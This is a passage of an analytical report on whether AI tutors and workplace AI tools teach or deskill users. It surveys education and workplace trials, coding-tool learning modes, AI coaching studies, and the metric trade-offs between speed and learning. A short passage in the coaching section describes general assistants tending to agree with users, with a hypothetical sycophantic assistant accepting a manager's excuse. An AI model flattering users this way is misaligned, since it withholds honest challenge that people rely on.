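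Students with Numi worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. A week later, they did slightly better on a quiz without AI, but the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Walker and colleagues report one clear gain, on a practised question, among students who had to get three in a row right. Even those students did no better on the broader measure of learning.

To judge its redesign, Khan Academy tracks "next-item correctness", whether students can solve the next problem on their own, and says early findings are promising. That is a much better target than the number of chats. But Numi raised accuracy on the next question without a clear gain a week later, so a team that relied on next-item correctness alone could easily overestimate how much its students were learning.

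### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested an assistant that it was considering for all its students. The Virtual Study Assistant ran on GPT-4o and used materials selected by each instructor to answer questions. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues put 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which instructors would offer the assistant. The trial covered 2,379 undergraduates.

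Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In the same-course comparison, students with access were also active online on fewer days (0.51 SD), and their recorded participation in discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 SD lower. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

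About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students who used it were more likely than their classmates to say they now asked their instructors fewer questions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues conclude that an AI tutor may draw students away from activities that help them learn.

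Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the trial doesn't support its main claims. Only about 15% of students with access opened the assistant, and about 40% of those did so just once. Most of the use came from one or two science courses. The assistant also did little tutoring, since it answered questions directly by default and only two instructors ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer. Because so few students used the assistant, offering it should have had almost no effect on the average, so Bartanen thinks readers could reasonably dismiss the large effects the trial reported.

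The arithmetic supports him. If the assistant had affected only the 15% who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD, to lower the average by 0.29 SD. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports that the findings held even for students who had access and didn't use it. So most of the difference, if real, must have come from something other than conversations with the assistant.

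The result might have come from a change in the course. Instructors who offered the assistant may have given less help themselves, or students may have taken it as permission to use ChatGPT for their assignments. The trial can't show whether either happened enough to explain the result.

Chance differences between instructors are another plausible explanation. The trial assigned the assistant to instructors, each with about 79 students who shared the same teaching and marking. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, the usual correction for grouping would divide the sample size by about 8.8, leaving the equivalent of 135 students in each arm. By the usual rule of thumb, a sample of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.34 SD or more. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of these differences but leaves fewer instructors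 to compare.

Final grades are also a poor measure of what students can do alone, because they can include homework and participation as well as exams. Students whose instructor sets fewer online quizzes will have less recorded participation, regardless of what they know. The trial shows that students may ignore an assistant their university provides, but it is weak evidence that the assistant made anyone less able. Maryland's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the university had no clear findings, and the university has put the wider launch on hold.

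### What 52 studies show

These conflicting results are typical of the field. In a November 2026 review for Stanford's SCALE Initiative, Walker and colleagues found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they had collected on AI in education, up from 20 in their previous review in March. The 52 include the studies of Tutor CoPilot and of LearnLM with Eedi. The Khanmigo and Maryland trials came out after the review's June cut-off.

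The review finds that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work. But neither use improves learning consistently. Several trials of tutors and hint systems found no benefit over ordinary materials. In others, students enjoyed working with the AI more but didn't learn more.

A newer experiment by Cao and colleagues complicates the case for withholding answers. It gave 199 American college students either the correct answer with an explanation straight away or encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer straight away scored higher on the later test. The best-known evidence for withholding answers is the Turkish trial, in which students with a coaching tutor did better on exams than those with an unrestricted chatbot. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help matters more than the style. The Turkish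 tutor drew on teachers' notes about each problem, while the hints in the newer experiment came from the AI alone.

Making students work alone first hasn't reliably helped either. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam with a reward at stake. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with a textbook alone. Walker and colleagues report that students who had to read alone for ten minutes before getting the tutor did worse than those who had it from the start. In a data science course, students who had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's wrote better hints, but did no better on the final test.

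Given this evidence, a team can't assume that its tutor teaches well just because it asks questions. But the evidence doesn't mean that a tutor should simply give answers. The students in these experiments had come to study, and a clear explanation can help someone who intends to learn from it. A teenager who wants to finish the homework may just copy the same explanation.

Giving AI to teachers instead of students can also harm learning. Unlike Tutor CoPilot, which gave tutors specific advice during a lesson, the AI in a trial with 193 teachers in Türkiye was a general assistant. The teachers who received it used it mostly to produce teaching materials. Their students' average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The students also became less motivated, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI.

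### Why the results differ

Whether students had to use the tutor explains part of the pattern. The Harvard students had appointments with their tutor and Rori's students had sessions at school, while the students in Tennessee and Maryland could ignore the AI. But setting time aside may not be enough. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues gave primary-school pupils session time for an AI reading programme. Nearly half of those working alone never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Pupils used it more when an adult sat with them to encourage them, but the National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford programme on tutoring, reports that their achievement didn't improve.

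Teachers may be able to raise use by assigning the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw. About 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to it. Their teachers chose the problems, and half the students solved at least two a week. Those students scored 0.11 SD higher on a later maths test than similar students who did less. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the difference may be due to keener students rather than the tutor.

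But the Numi experiment shows that using a tutor doesn't guarantee learning, partly because time spent talking to the tutor replaces practice when the session has a fixed length. If a tutor takes up a fifth of the session, the remaining practice has to teach 25% more per minute to match a full session of practice (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). Numi's students answered more accurately but got through fewer questions, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. In the experiment with 334 students, by contrast, the tutor didn't reduce the effort students put into reading, which may be one reason it helped.

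The comparison group matters just as much. LearnLM, with an expert checking its messages, only matched human tutors, but that may be very good, since human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD on average. Khanmigo's students were compared with classmates who were also getting remedial lessons, most of them also using software. In the Maryland trial, students without the official assistant could still use ChatGPT, so both groups had access to AI. A product that teaches much better than a textbook might add nothing for students who already have a capable chatbot.

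The tests also differed in scope. The Harvard test covered the lesson students had just finished, while MAP covers several years of school maths. A student who learns to divide fractions perfectly may gain many points on a fractions quiz and very few on MAP. This alone could make a tutor's effect look several times larger in a short experiment than in a school trial, even if the tutor taught equally well in both.

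Gains can also shrink with time. In an online economics course in Türkiye with 28,833 students, personalised AI messages about studying raised midterm scores modestly but had no significant effect on final exam scores. In two American studies, gains lasted three days to a week after the lesson. Among the 32 newest studies in the Stanford review, the longest stated delay before an unaided test is 45 days. In that study, Brazilian students who had prepared a presentation without AI scored higher than those who had used ordinary ChatGPT, rather than an AI tutor, to prepare.

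## Can AI tools used at work build skill?

AI tools used at work can build skill, at least when they show people good examples of a task they then do themselves. Customer service staff seem to have kept some of what they learned from an AI tool, and people who practised writing with AI wrote better letters without it a day later. Consultants who used ChatGPT for data science, however, did far better work with it but ended up knowing no more about the subject than colleagues who worked without it.

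### How work differs from school

A student's finished exercise is usually of no use to anyone else, so the only reason to do it is to learn. At work, people need the result. Suppose the junior programmer's manager needs correct sales totals for the month by noon. If the assistant gives a hint about loops instead of fixing the bug, the totals take longer. Nobody will test the programmer on a similar bug next month without the assistant, so neither the programmer nor the manager will find out whether the programmer learned anything.

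Michael Schrage, a research fellow at MIT, describes "delegation drift", in which people hand an AI a little more work each time it gives good advice. They can keep meeting their output targets while their judgement gets worse. In the interview *From Better Outputs to Better Outcomes*, Schrage told Krass that companies should measure learning as well as output. Schrage draws the idea from clients and classes, and the interview gives no data on how common the problem is.

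There is better evidence that managers can misjudge people's skill from their AI-assisted work. In the puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with the AI overestimated how well they would do after losing access to it.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for a similar problem in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, between 2018 and 2025. Yao treats three changes as signs of AI use: more solutions accepted at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries while debugging. However, a programmer who has improved without AI would also need fewer attempts. Two programmers who do use AI can also show the same signs although one is learning from it and the other is letting it do the practice. Yao argues that testing them without AI helps to tell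 them apart.

One advantage of work over school is that people do similar tasks hundreds of times and see whether a customer or colleague is satisfied with the result. Even a tool that teaches very little each time could therefore teach a lot in a year.

### Customer service during outages

The best evidence of learning on the job comes from a workplace where the AI tool occasionally stopped working. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3 to different agents at different times. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

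With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30% more. New agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. These gains are in assisted performance, so they could reflect learning, reliance on the tool or both.

The outages help separate the two. They lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and agents couldn't plan for them. On 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The assistant normally made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

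During outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they first got it. They were barely faster in outages that came a month after they started using it, but clearly faster after three months. Ordinary experience can't easily explain this, because only agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month were faster during later outages. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster than before. But agents chose whether to follow the suggestions, so those who did may have been keener to learn in the first place.

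The direction of the gain is more believable than its size. When the assistant was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before its introduction, so the outage estimates imply that agents may have been quicker without it than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and that customers may have brought different problems during them. They also had no record of which chats solved the customer's problem, so a shorter chat could mean that the agent knew the answer or gave up sooner.

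Still, one plausible reason the agents learned is that the assistant suggested actual words for the problem in front of them, and they could see how the customer reacted. Their earlier training consisted of short weekly sessions in which a manager reviewed a few chats and often just told them to work faster. With the assistant, less skilled agents began to write more like the most skilled ones, who had little to gain from this themselves. The quality of the most skilled agents' chats fell slightly with the assistant, yet they followed its suggestions more often over time.

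### Practising with a good example

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether good examples can teach. They recruited people online and taught them five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Participants then practised by rewriting a badly written cover letter. Some had an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter to follow the principles, and they could edit the result. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a different letter without AI.

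In the first experiment, with 2,238 people, those who practised with the tool made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone, and spent slightly less time. They then wrote better letters without the tool, by 0.38 SD that day and 0.41 SD the next. But the people who had practised alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all, so the AI group was compared with people who had learned very little from about four minutes of practice.

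The second experiment compared the AI tool with stronger alternatives. Its 2,997 participants wrote a letter and came back a day later to improve it. One group used the AI tool, another used Google Search, and a third used comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. In the test without help, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group and 0.20 SD higher than the editor group.

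The scoring probably favoured the AI group, because GPT-4o marked each letter on the five principles and the AI tool's rewrites followed those principles more closely than the editors' did. Lira and colleagues therefore also asked people which of two letters would be more likely to get its writer an interview. In the first experiment, letters from the AI group won 54% of these comparisons and letters from people who had practised alone won 50%. In the second, letters from the AI and editor groups each won 51%. By this measure, practising with AI helped a little, and about as much as a professional editor did, though the tool costs almost nothing to use.

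A third experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests that the tool worked by showing people an example, and that working with the AI added no measurable benefit beyond that. Some participants could only look at a letter that the AI had rewritten, not edit it. They did just as well in the test as people who practised with the tool, and spent over two minutes less. In the follow-up a day later, they were still 0.32 SD ahead of those who had practised alone.

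These results are hard to apply directly to a job. The participants used the tool once, right after a lesson on what to look for, and most said they wanted to improve their writing. An employee who has AI rewrite ten emails a day may soon stop reading the rewrites. Lira and colleagues expect time pressure to reduce the benefit, and they don't know whether examples would work as well in mathematics or programming, where the finished answer often doesn't show the steps behind it.

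### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested what happens when people use AI for work they don't know how to do. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 BCG consultants to two groups (*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*). One group had ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The other had a session on common data science resources, such as Google and the programming website Stack Overflow. Each consultant was then given two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The tasks were cleaning data in Python, checking a statistical analysis and predicting football results.

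The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. Their coding scores were close enough to those of BCG's data scientists, who had worked without AI, that the difference could have been due to chance. The consultants did contribute something, because the researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

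Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, including one on selecting rows of data in Python and one on the probability of getting heads three times in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better than the other group. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

The consultants who used AI also did no worse on the test than those who had struggled through the same tasks without it. If struggling was what taught people, the group without AI should have learned more. Three hours may be too short to learn data science, or five questions may be too few to detect a modest gain. About half the consultants also dropped out before finishing. The trial therefore shows that people can produce skilled work without acquiring the skill, but it doesn't show that the AI stopped them from learning.

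The consultants' trust in the AI is more worrying. Afterwards, the researchers described several problems and asked how likely ChatGPT was to solve each one. For the four it couldn't solve, the group that had used it rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. A manager who sees these consultants produce near-expert work might assign them more data science, even though they know too little of it to catch the AI's mistakes and have become more confident that it won't make any.

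### Why some people learned from the AI

What the AI produced is probably part of the explanation. A good reply to an angry customer shows the agent what to say, and a well-written letter shows the writer how to be short and clear. But a Python program can work without showing why its author chose one method over another. The writers had also just learned the principles their example illustrated, while the consultants' training covered how to use ChatGPT, not data science.

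The agents had months to try suggestions on real customers, while the consultants had only two tasks. But the writers learned from a single example in a few minutes, so at least some skills can be learned without repetition.

The tests also differed. The agents and writers did the same kind of task again without AI, while the consultants answered questions about the ideas behind their tasks. The writers might have done less well on a different kind of document, and the consultants might have done better if asked to clean a second dataset. None of the three studies varied one of these conditions alone, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

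If examples are most useful when people can see the reasoning behind them, an assistant for programmers could help by explaining its choices or leaving some of them to the user. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who asked how the AI's code worked did better on the later quiz, but only a few asked, and they chose to, so asking may not have caused the better scores. Several coding tools can now explain their choices, leave some to the user, or do both.

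### Coding tools that teach

In Claude Code's Explanatory and Learning styles, Claude explains its decisions, and in the Learning style it also leaves some of the code for the user to write. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, the explanations appear in the conversation as short blocks labelled "Insight", each with two or three points about the code.

Suppose the junior programmer asks for a program that reports the shop's monthly sales. In the Learning style, Claude writes the routine parts, then stops when it reaches a design decision, such as what to do about an order with no price. It puts a `TODO(human)` comment in the file and sends a message explaining what it has built, what the programmer should write and what to consider. Claude waits until the programmer has written a few lines and says they are done, then gives one Insight about their code and carries on.

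This works well for an experienced programmer who wants to stay involved in the important decisions. It suits the junior programmer less well, because Claude treats a loop over the days of the month as routine and writes it itself. A company could fix this by writing its own style, in a text file that tells Claude to leave every loop to the user.

An output style only gives Claude instructions, and Anthropic warns that nothing enforces them. The styles also don't affect most subagents, the separate AI workers that Claude can give parts of a job, so a programmer won't get exercises from the code those subagents write. A programmer in a hurry can also switch, from the next message, to the Proactive style, in which Claude starts immediately and makes the routine decisions. Both teaching styles cost more because they produce longer replies, and Anthropic's *Explanatory Output Style*, which describes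 a plugin version, also warns about extra usage.

Google added a similar feature, Learn Mode, to Colab, its website for writing and running Python, in April 2026. When it is on, Colab's Gemini assistant explains the steps and the ideas behind them but leaves the user to write the code, according to *Introducing Learn Mode* (Shumway and LaPresta, 2026). Users can also save their own instructions for the assistant in a notebook, a document containing code, and anyone who receives the notebook gets the instructions too. A senior colleague could therefore set up the assistant to teach a new employee, who wouldn't have to find the right setting.

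*Learning Opportunities*, an add-on by Cat Hicks for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, has the assistant offer a 10- to 15-minute exercise based on the new code after a programmer finishes something substantial, such as reorganising a database. It might ask the programmer to predict what a function will do, find what could go wrong or explain a component as if to a new colleague. It then waits for an answer. At the start of a later session, it can ask what the programmer remembers from the last one.

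The add-on stops offering exercises for the session once the programmer has declined one or completed two. This suits a job with deadlines because the programmer can deliver the work first, but the exercise is then easy to skip because the programmer already has what they needed.

None of these developers reports testing whether the features leave people better able to program on their own. Anthropic published Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial, but that tested an ordinary chat assistant. Hicks's add-on comes with a guide to measuring its effects in a team, using survey questions about how programmers are doing and whether they feel AI threatens their skills. The answers are useful, but they can't show whether a programmer has become better at finding bugs.

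### Microsoft's advice on what to leave to people

Microsoft's broader guidance on designing AI tools for office work, *Outcomes over output*, argues that as software takes over routine tasks, people's most valuable work becomes framing problems, interpreting ambiguity and generating insight. Microsoft says AI should support that thinking without replacing it, and that designers have to decide where help adds value "without eroding human judgment or growth".

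The guidance has four principles, which apply, for example, when an employee asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, for a proposal to open a second shop.

| Principle | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Clarify intent before action | Ask what decision the proposal should lead to, and by when |
| Make reasoning visible | Show the sales figures it relied on, their sources and the options it rejected |
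| Introduce productive friction | Ask how confident the employee is in the sales forecast before finishing |
| Keep cognition in flow | Suggest changes inside the document, where the employee can undo them |

The third principle conflicts with the fourth, because a question that makes someone think also interrupts them. Microsoft recommends keeping these interruptions brief and well timed, but gives no rule for choosing when to interrupt.

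The advice to automate routine work and leave judgement to people has a more serious problem for anyone new to a job, because people often develop judgement by doing the routine work. An analyst who has cleaned a hundred sets of sales data by hand knows what a suspicious figure looks like, while one who has always had clean data from an AI assistant may not. An experienced employee loses little by handing over the cleaning, but the assistant might do better to leave some of it to a beginner, even though it is the easiest part to automate.

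Microsoft describes its principles as emerging and some of the features as early experiments. It cites research to support them, but doesn't report whether people who use Copilot this way become more capable.

### AI coaching for goals and careers

Other products aim to help people with their own goals, such as becoming a better manager or changing career, whereas a coaching tutor gives hints on a problem that has a right answer. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, Potel and Kumashiro (2026) count a conversation with AI as coaching if it helps someone clarify goals, reflect, get feedback, plan, stay motivated or change their behaviour.

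In each cycle of a typical course of coaching, the client sets a goal, makes a plan and reports back at the next session, and the coach helps them change the plan or the goal if necessary. Suppose a new manager wants to delegate more. An AI coach might ask which task the manager finds hardest to give up and why, then get them to choose who will take it over and when. A week later, it would ask what happened. If the AI drafted the message handing over the task, the manager might delegate sooner but would get less practice at deciding what to say.

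The best-known trials predate today's chatbots. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reports two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. In the first, begun in 2017, a random half of 210 students had a human coach. In the second, begun in 2019, half of 268 students had a chatbot called Vici. Students in the control groups received a fact sheet and set their own goals. All four groups reported on their goals eight times.

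| Group | Students analysed | Goal score at the start | Seventh report | Final report | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 94 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 13.5 |
| Control, first trial | 85 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 | 11.8 |
| AI coach | 75 | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 15.1 |
| Control, second trial | 73 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 7.8 |

Terblanche and colleagues conclude that both kinds of coaching helped and that the AI was as effective as the human coaches by the end. At the seventh report, each coached group had gained about 6 points more than its control group. By the final report, the AI group's advantage was 7.3 points, or about 0.4 SD, while the human coaches' advantage had shrunk to 1.7 points because their control group caught up. Because the results changed this much between the two reports, they are a weak basis for ranking the coaches.

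The trials also did not randomly assign students to a human or an AI coach. The two groups came from different years, and the AI trial ended in August 2020, during the pandemic. Only 56% of students with the AI coach submitted all eight reports, compared with 90% of those with a human coach, and the analysis left out everyone who missed one. Students the chatbot didn't help may have been the most likely to stop reporting.

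The trial lasted ten months, which is long for a trial of this kind, but students rated their own progress. They knew whether they had a coach, and those who had spent months discussing a goal may have felt closer to it, or wanted to say so. A higher score could mean that students had learned to manage their work better, chosen easier goals or rated themselves more generously.

A more recent trial, *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (2025), measured the "working alliance", or how well a person and their coach work together, which is still further from skill. Participants chose a goal for the next month and had one 60-minute session with either a professional coach or a simulated AI coach. They filled in a survey about the alliance immediately afterwards, and the researchers interviewed half of them about the session two weeks later. This design can show whether people are willing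 to work with an AI coach, but not whether they change.

Coaching researchers care about the relationship between coach and client because many studies link it to success, and Terblanche and colleagues call it the most important factor. But Potel and Kumashiro cite a study of human coaching in which clients' satisfaction with the relationship didn't predict how well they did, while relationships that focused on goals led to the best results 12 weeks later. They also describe a Danish experiment in which a robot with no AI recited prewritten lines, and people still became more confident that they would keep up a change in their behaviour. If a script can do that, a rise in confidence is weak evidence of an AI coach's quality.

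A review covering education and health, but not workplaces, found that purpose-built coaching chatbots can improve motivation and some behaviour in the short term, but that their longer-term effects were inconsistent. Many of the studies were small pilots without a comparison group. In a year-long study, people made little use of a chatbot that gave feedback on their writing, and some asked for a human coach.

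Hardly any studies have tested general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which most people now use for this purpose. These assistants can discuss a career far more flexibly than older chatbots, but they also tend to agree with their users, as Potel and Kumashiro point out. The new manager might say that nobody on the team is ready to take on more work. A good coach would ask what the manager has done to prepare the team, while a sycophantic assistant might accept the excuse and help the manager plan a longer working week.

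## How should a product team weigh growth against speed?

A product team should use some of users' time to teach a skill when users want or will need that skill and will use it often enough to justify the time. This depends on the person and the task, so no single setting suits everyone. It also depends on who buys the product, because the buyer may gain from faster work while someone else is harmed by the loss of skill.

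### Whose choice it is

In January 2026, Anthropic published a test for this choice in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses in training its models (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Under this test, reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest.

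Under this test, a junior programmer who needs the sales totals by noon should get the corrected loop. If the programmer said last week that they wanted to get better at debugging, a hint is better when there is no deadline. The test doesn't settle what to do when the programmer wants to improve and also has a deadline. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider people's immediate requests, deeper goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing, and leave the balance to its judgement. One sensible compromise is to fix the loop before noon and offer a similar bug for practice later.

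People also need the right facts to reflect on. The Turkish students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, so they might well have endorsed their reliance on it. A team could tell users about the trade-off before asking them to choose, for example that programmers who get immediate fixes finish six minutes sooner but find fewer bugs alone a month later. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a tool that helps people look back over two weeks of their own AI use and consider which kinds of thinking they want to keep doing. The tool relies on self-reports, so it can help people decide what they want but can't show whether a skill has declined.

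Anthropic lets companies that build products on Claude change its default behaviour and stop users from changing it back. A school could therefore have Claude withhold answers from pupils who want them, and an employer could have it skip explanations for staff who want to learn.

### Objections to slowing people down

Adults usually know better than a product team how to spend their time. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, includes the principle that withholding help because a person supposedly can't handle it is disrespectful and usually mistaken. A programmer who asks for a fix may have to leave in ten minutes to pick up a child from school, and may not have time to answer a question first.

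A team that gives answers by default also influences what people learn. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers accept that what people want now may conflict with what is good for them, and that cultures differ about what is good. They want developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values. They don't propose replacing people's preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. The charge of paternalism is weak when an adult has chosen coaching and can get the answer with one click, but much stronger when a team makes hints compulsory for every adult.

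A second objection is that users who dislike hints will go to a rival. Suppose coaching raises unassisted scores by 0.3 SD among people who stay, but 60% leave for an assistant that gives answers immediately. The average gain across everyone who started is then 0.12 SD. Those who left are no worse at debugging than if the first assistant had also given them answers, so coaching still produces more learning overall. But the company has lost more than half its customers. The trials of coaching tutors provide little evidence about how many people would leave, because researchers or schools usually chose the tool.

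A third objection is that some skills are no longer worth keeping. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that people need only avoid losing "fundamental" skills. On this view, people may rely on a pocket calculator, but not on a language model to write their first academic essay. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, calls the worry about de-skilling "far from fanciful". But *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) quotes passages from the same essay arguing that human ability lies partly in networks of people who supply what others lack. For example, no single person knows how to make a pencil, which takes foresters, miners and chemists.

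This objection is right about many skills. A shop owner who wants the month's sales totals doesn't need to understand Python loops, but a junior programmer does, at least while the job includes judging code.

### Who checks the AI's work

Someone still has to notice when the AI is wrong. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. An engineer who reads code badly can still approve it, but that approval does little to catch mistakes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* describes the more general problem that people need expertise to supervise AI, and relying on AI may weaken that expertise.

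*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a year-long study of cancer specialists, found that with AI they planned treatment faster and saw more patients, and their plans were slightly better. But it also found signs that they became less sharp over time at planning by hand and at checking plans. One physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes doubting their own view when they disagreed with it. A hospital administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" The question was reasonable because patients were benefiting, but staff risked failing to catch a bad plan later.

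The blogger carlolc argues in *No, AI won't deskill students* that people don't have to be able to produce work to judge it. That seems right for some work, since a restaurant critic doesn't have to be a chef. But critics usually develop their judgement by eating a great many meals. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the developers who had an AI assistant fell furthest behind on the debugging questions, which come closest to testing whether someone can check code. A team may therefore be able to drop practice in writing code, but it should keep some practice in finding errors.

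### Three ways to write the target

Suppose the debugging assistant's team has tested four versions. *T* is the average number of minutes a programmer takes per bug, and *U* is the average score out of 100 on an unassisted test a month later.

| Version | *T* | *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fix | 10 | 60 |
| Fix, then a practice question | 12 | 64 |
| One hint, then the fix | 14 | 65 |
| Full coaching | 16 | 69 |

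The team could make learning its primary metric and limit the lost time, for example to four minutes:

maximise *U*, subject to *T* ≤ 14.

This rule selects the version with one hint, even though that version takes two minutes longer than the practice question and gains only one more point, because the rule ignores differences in time within the limit. The limit also applies to the average time added, so a version could meet it by adding no time to most bugs and an hour to a few, which would be intolerable on the day of a deadline.

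Alternatively, the team could make speed its primary metric and set a floor for unassisted performance:

minimise *T*, subject to *U* ≥ 62.

This rule selects the practice question, and learning above 62 doesn't count for anything extra. The average can also stay above the floor while beginners decline, if experienced programmers improve, so beginners need a separate floor.

A floor can also fail gradually if the team compares each release only with the one before. Suppose each release lowers unassisted scores by 0.03 SD. Few experiments are large enough to detect a fall that small, so the team will probably miss it every time, and after ten releases scores will be 0.3 SD lower. To catch this, the team can keep a small random group on the original version and compare every new release with that group.

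The third option is a weighted sum:

maximise *U* − λ*T*,

where λ is the number of test points the team would give up to save one minute per bug. The choice can depend heavily on this number.

| λ | Immediate fix | Practice question | One hint | Full coaching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 53 | Full coaching |
| 1.5 | 45 | 46 | 44 | 45 | Practice question |
| 2.5 | 35 | 34 | 30 | 29 | Immediate fix |

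Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.3 switches the choice from full coaching to the practice question. No value of λ selects the version with one hint, even though it teaches the most within a four-minute limit. A sum also lets a team offset lost skill with saved time, and time is usually easier to save. A team under pressure will tend to work on whichever part of the sum improves first.

Making learning the primary metric suits a product that people use to learn. For most workplace tools, optimizing for speed with a floor on learning is more realistic, provided the team measures the floor against a fixed version. A weighted sum is useful only if the team can justify its choice of λ, for example by working out when coaching saves more time than it takes.

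### When coaching repays the time

Suppose a programmer uses full coaching for 20 bugs, at a cost of 6 extra minutes each, then returns to immediate fixes. The programmer now describes problems better and spots wrong fixes sooner, which saves 2 minutes on every later bug. After *n* more bugs, the net saving in minutes is

2*n* − 6 × 20.

The coaching took 120 minutes, and it takes 60 further bugs to make up that time. At five bugs a week, that happens 12 weeks after the coaching ends.

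| What happens after the coaching | Further bugs | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer keeps debugging for 20 weeks | 100 | 80 minutes |
| The programmer keeps debugging for 12 weeks | 60 | 0 |
| The programmer changes jobs after 6 weeks and stops debugging | 30 | −60 minutes |
| AI takes over the task immediately | 0 | −120 minutes |

If the programmer stops using the product but keeps debugging, they may still save much of the time, because the saving comes from their own skill. The company then sees a lost customer, even though the programmer considers the coaching time well spent. Someone who gives up after ten coached bugs has spent 60 minutes. If they have learned half as much and save 1 minute per bug, they also recover their time after 60 more bugs. But if the skill develops only towards the end of the coaching, they have wasted the hour.

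Nobody knows when AI will take over a task, but the team can estimate a probability. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each week that the programmer will never have to do the task again, the task will last another ten weeks on average. Over those weeks, coaching would save the programmer 100 minutes across 50 bugs, slightly less time than the coaching takes. At 5% a week, the expected saving is 200 minutes, so the coaching is worthwhile.

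Forgetting can matter just as much. If the two-minute saving shrinks by 2% with each bug, the total saved is at most 100 minutes (2 / 0.02), so the coaching won't break even however long the programmer stays. Occasional practice might prevent the forgetting, but it also takes time.

But the calculation leaves out mistakes. Suppose AI does all the fixing, the programmer only approves the results, and coaching no longer saves any time on routine work. If coaching helps the programmer catch one extra bad fix in every 200, and each would have taken ten hours to put right, it saves an average of three minutes per bug. The coaching then breaks even after 40 bugs. Automating a task therefore removes the reason to learn it only if nobody has to check the results or if mistakes are quick to fix.

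The team can also use these figures to set the weight λ. Full coaching raises test scores by 9 points, which saves 2*n* minutes later, while each extra minute per bug adds 20 minutes over the coaching period. If every point is worth the same, λ should be (9 × 20) / (2*n*), or 90 / *n*. For a programmer with 100 bugs ahead, λ is 0.9 and full coaching has the highest score. For one with 30 bugs ahead, λ is 3 and the immediate fix has the highest score.

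### When reliance grows with use

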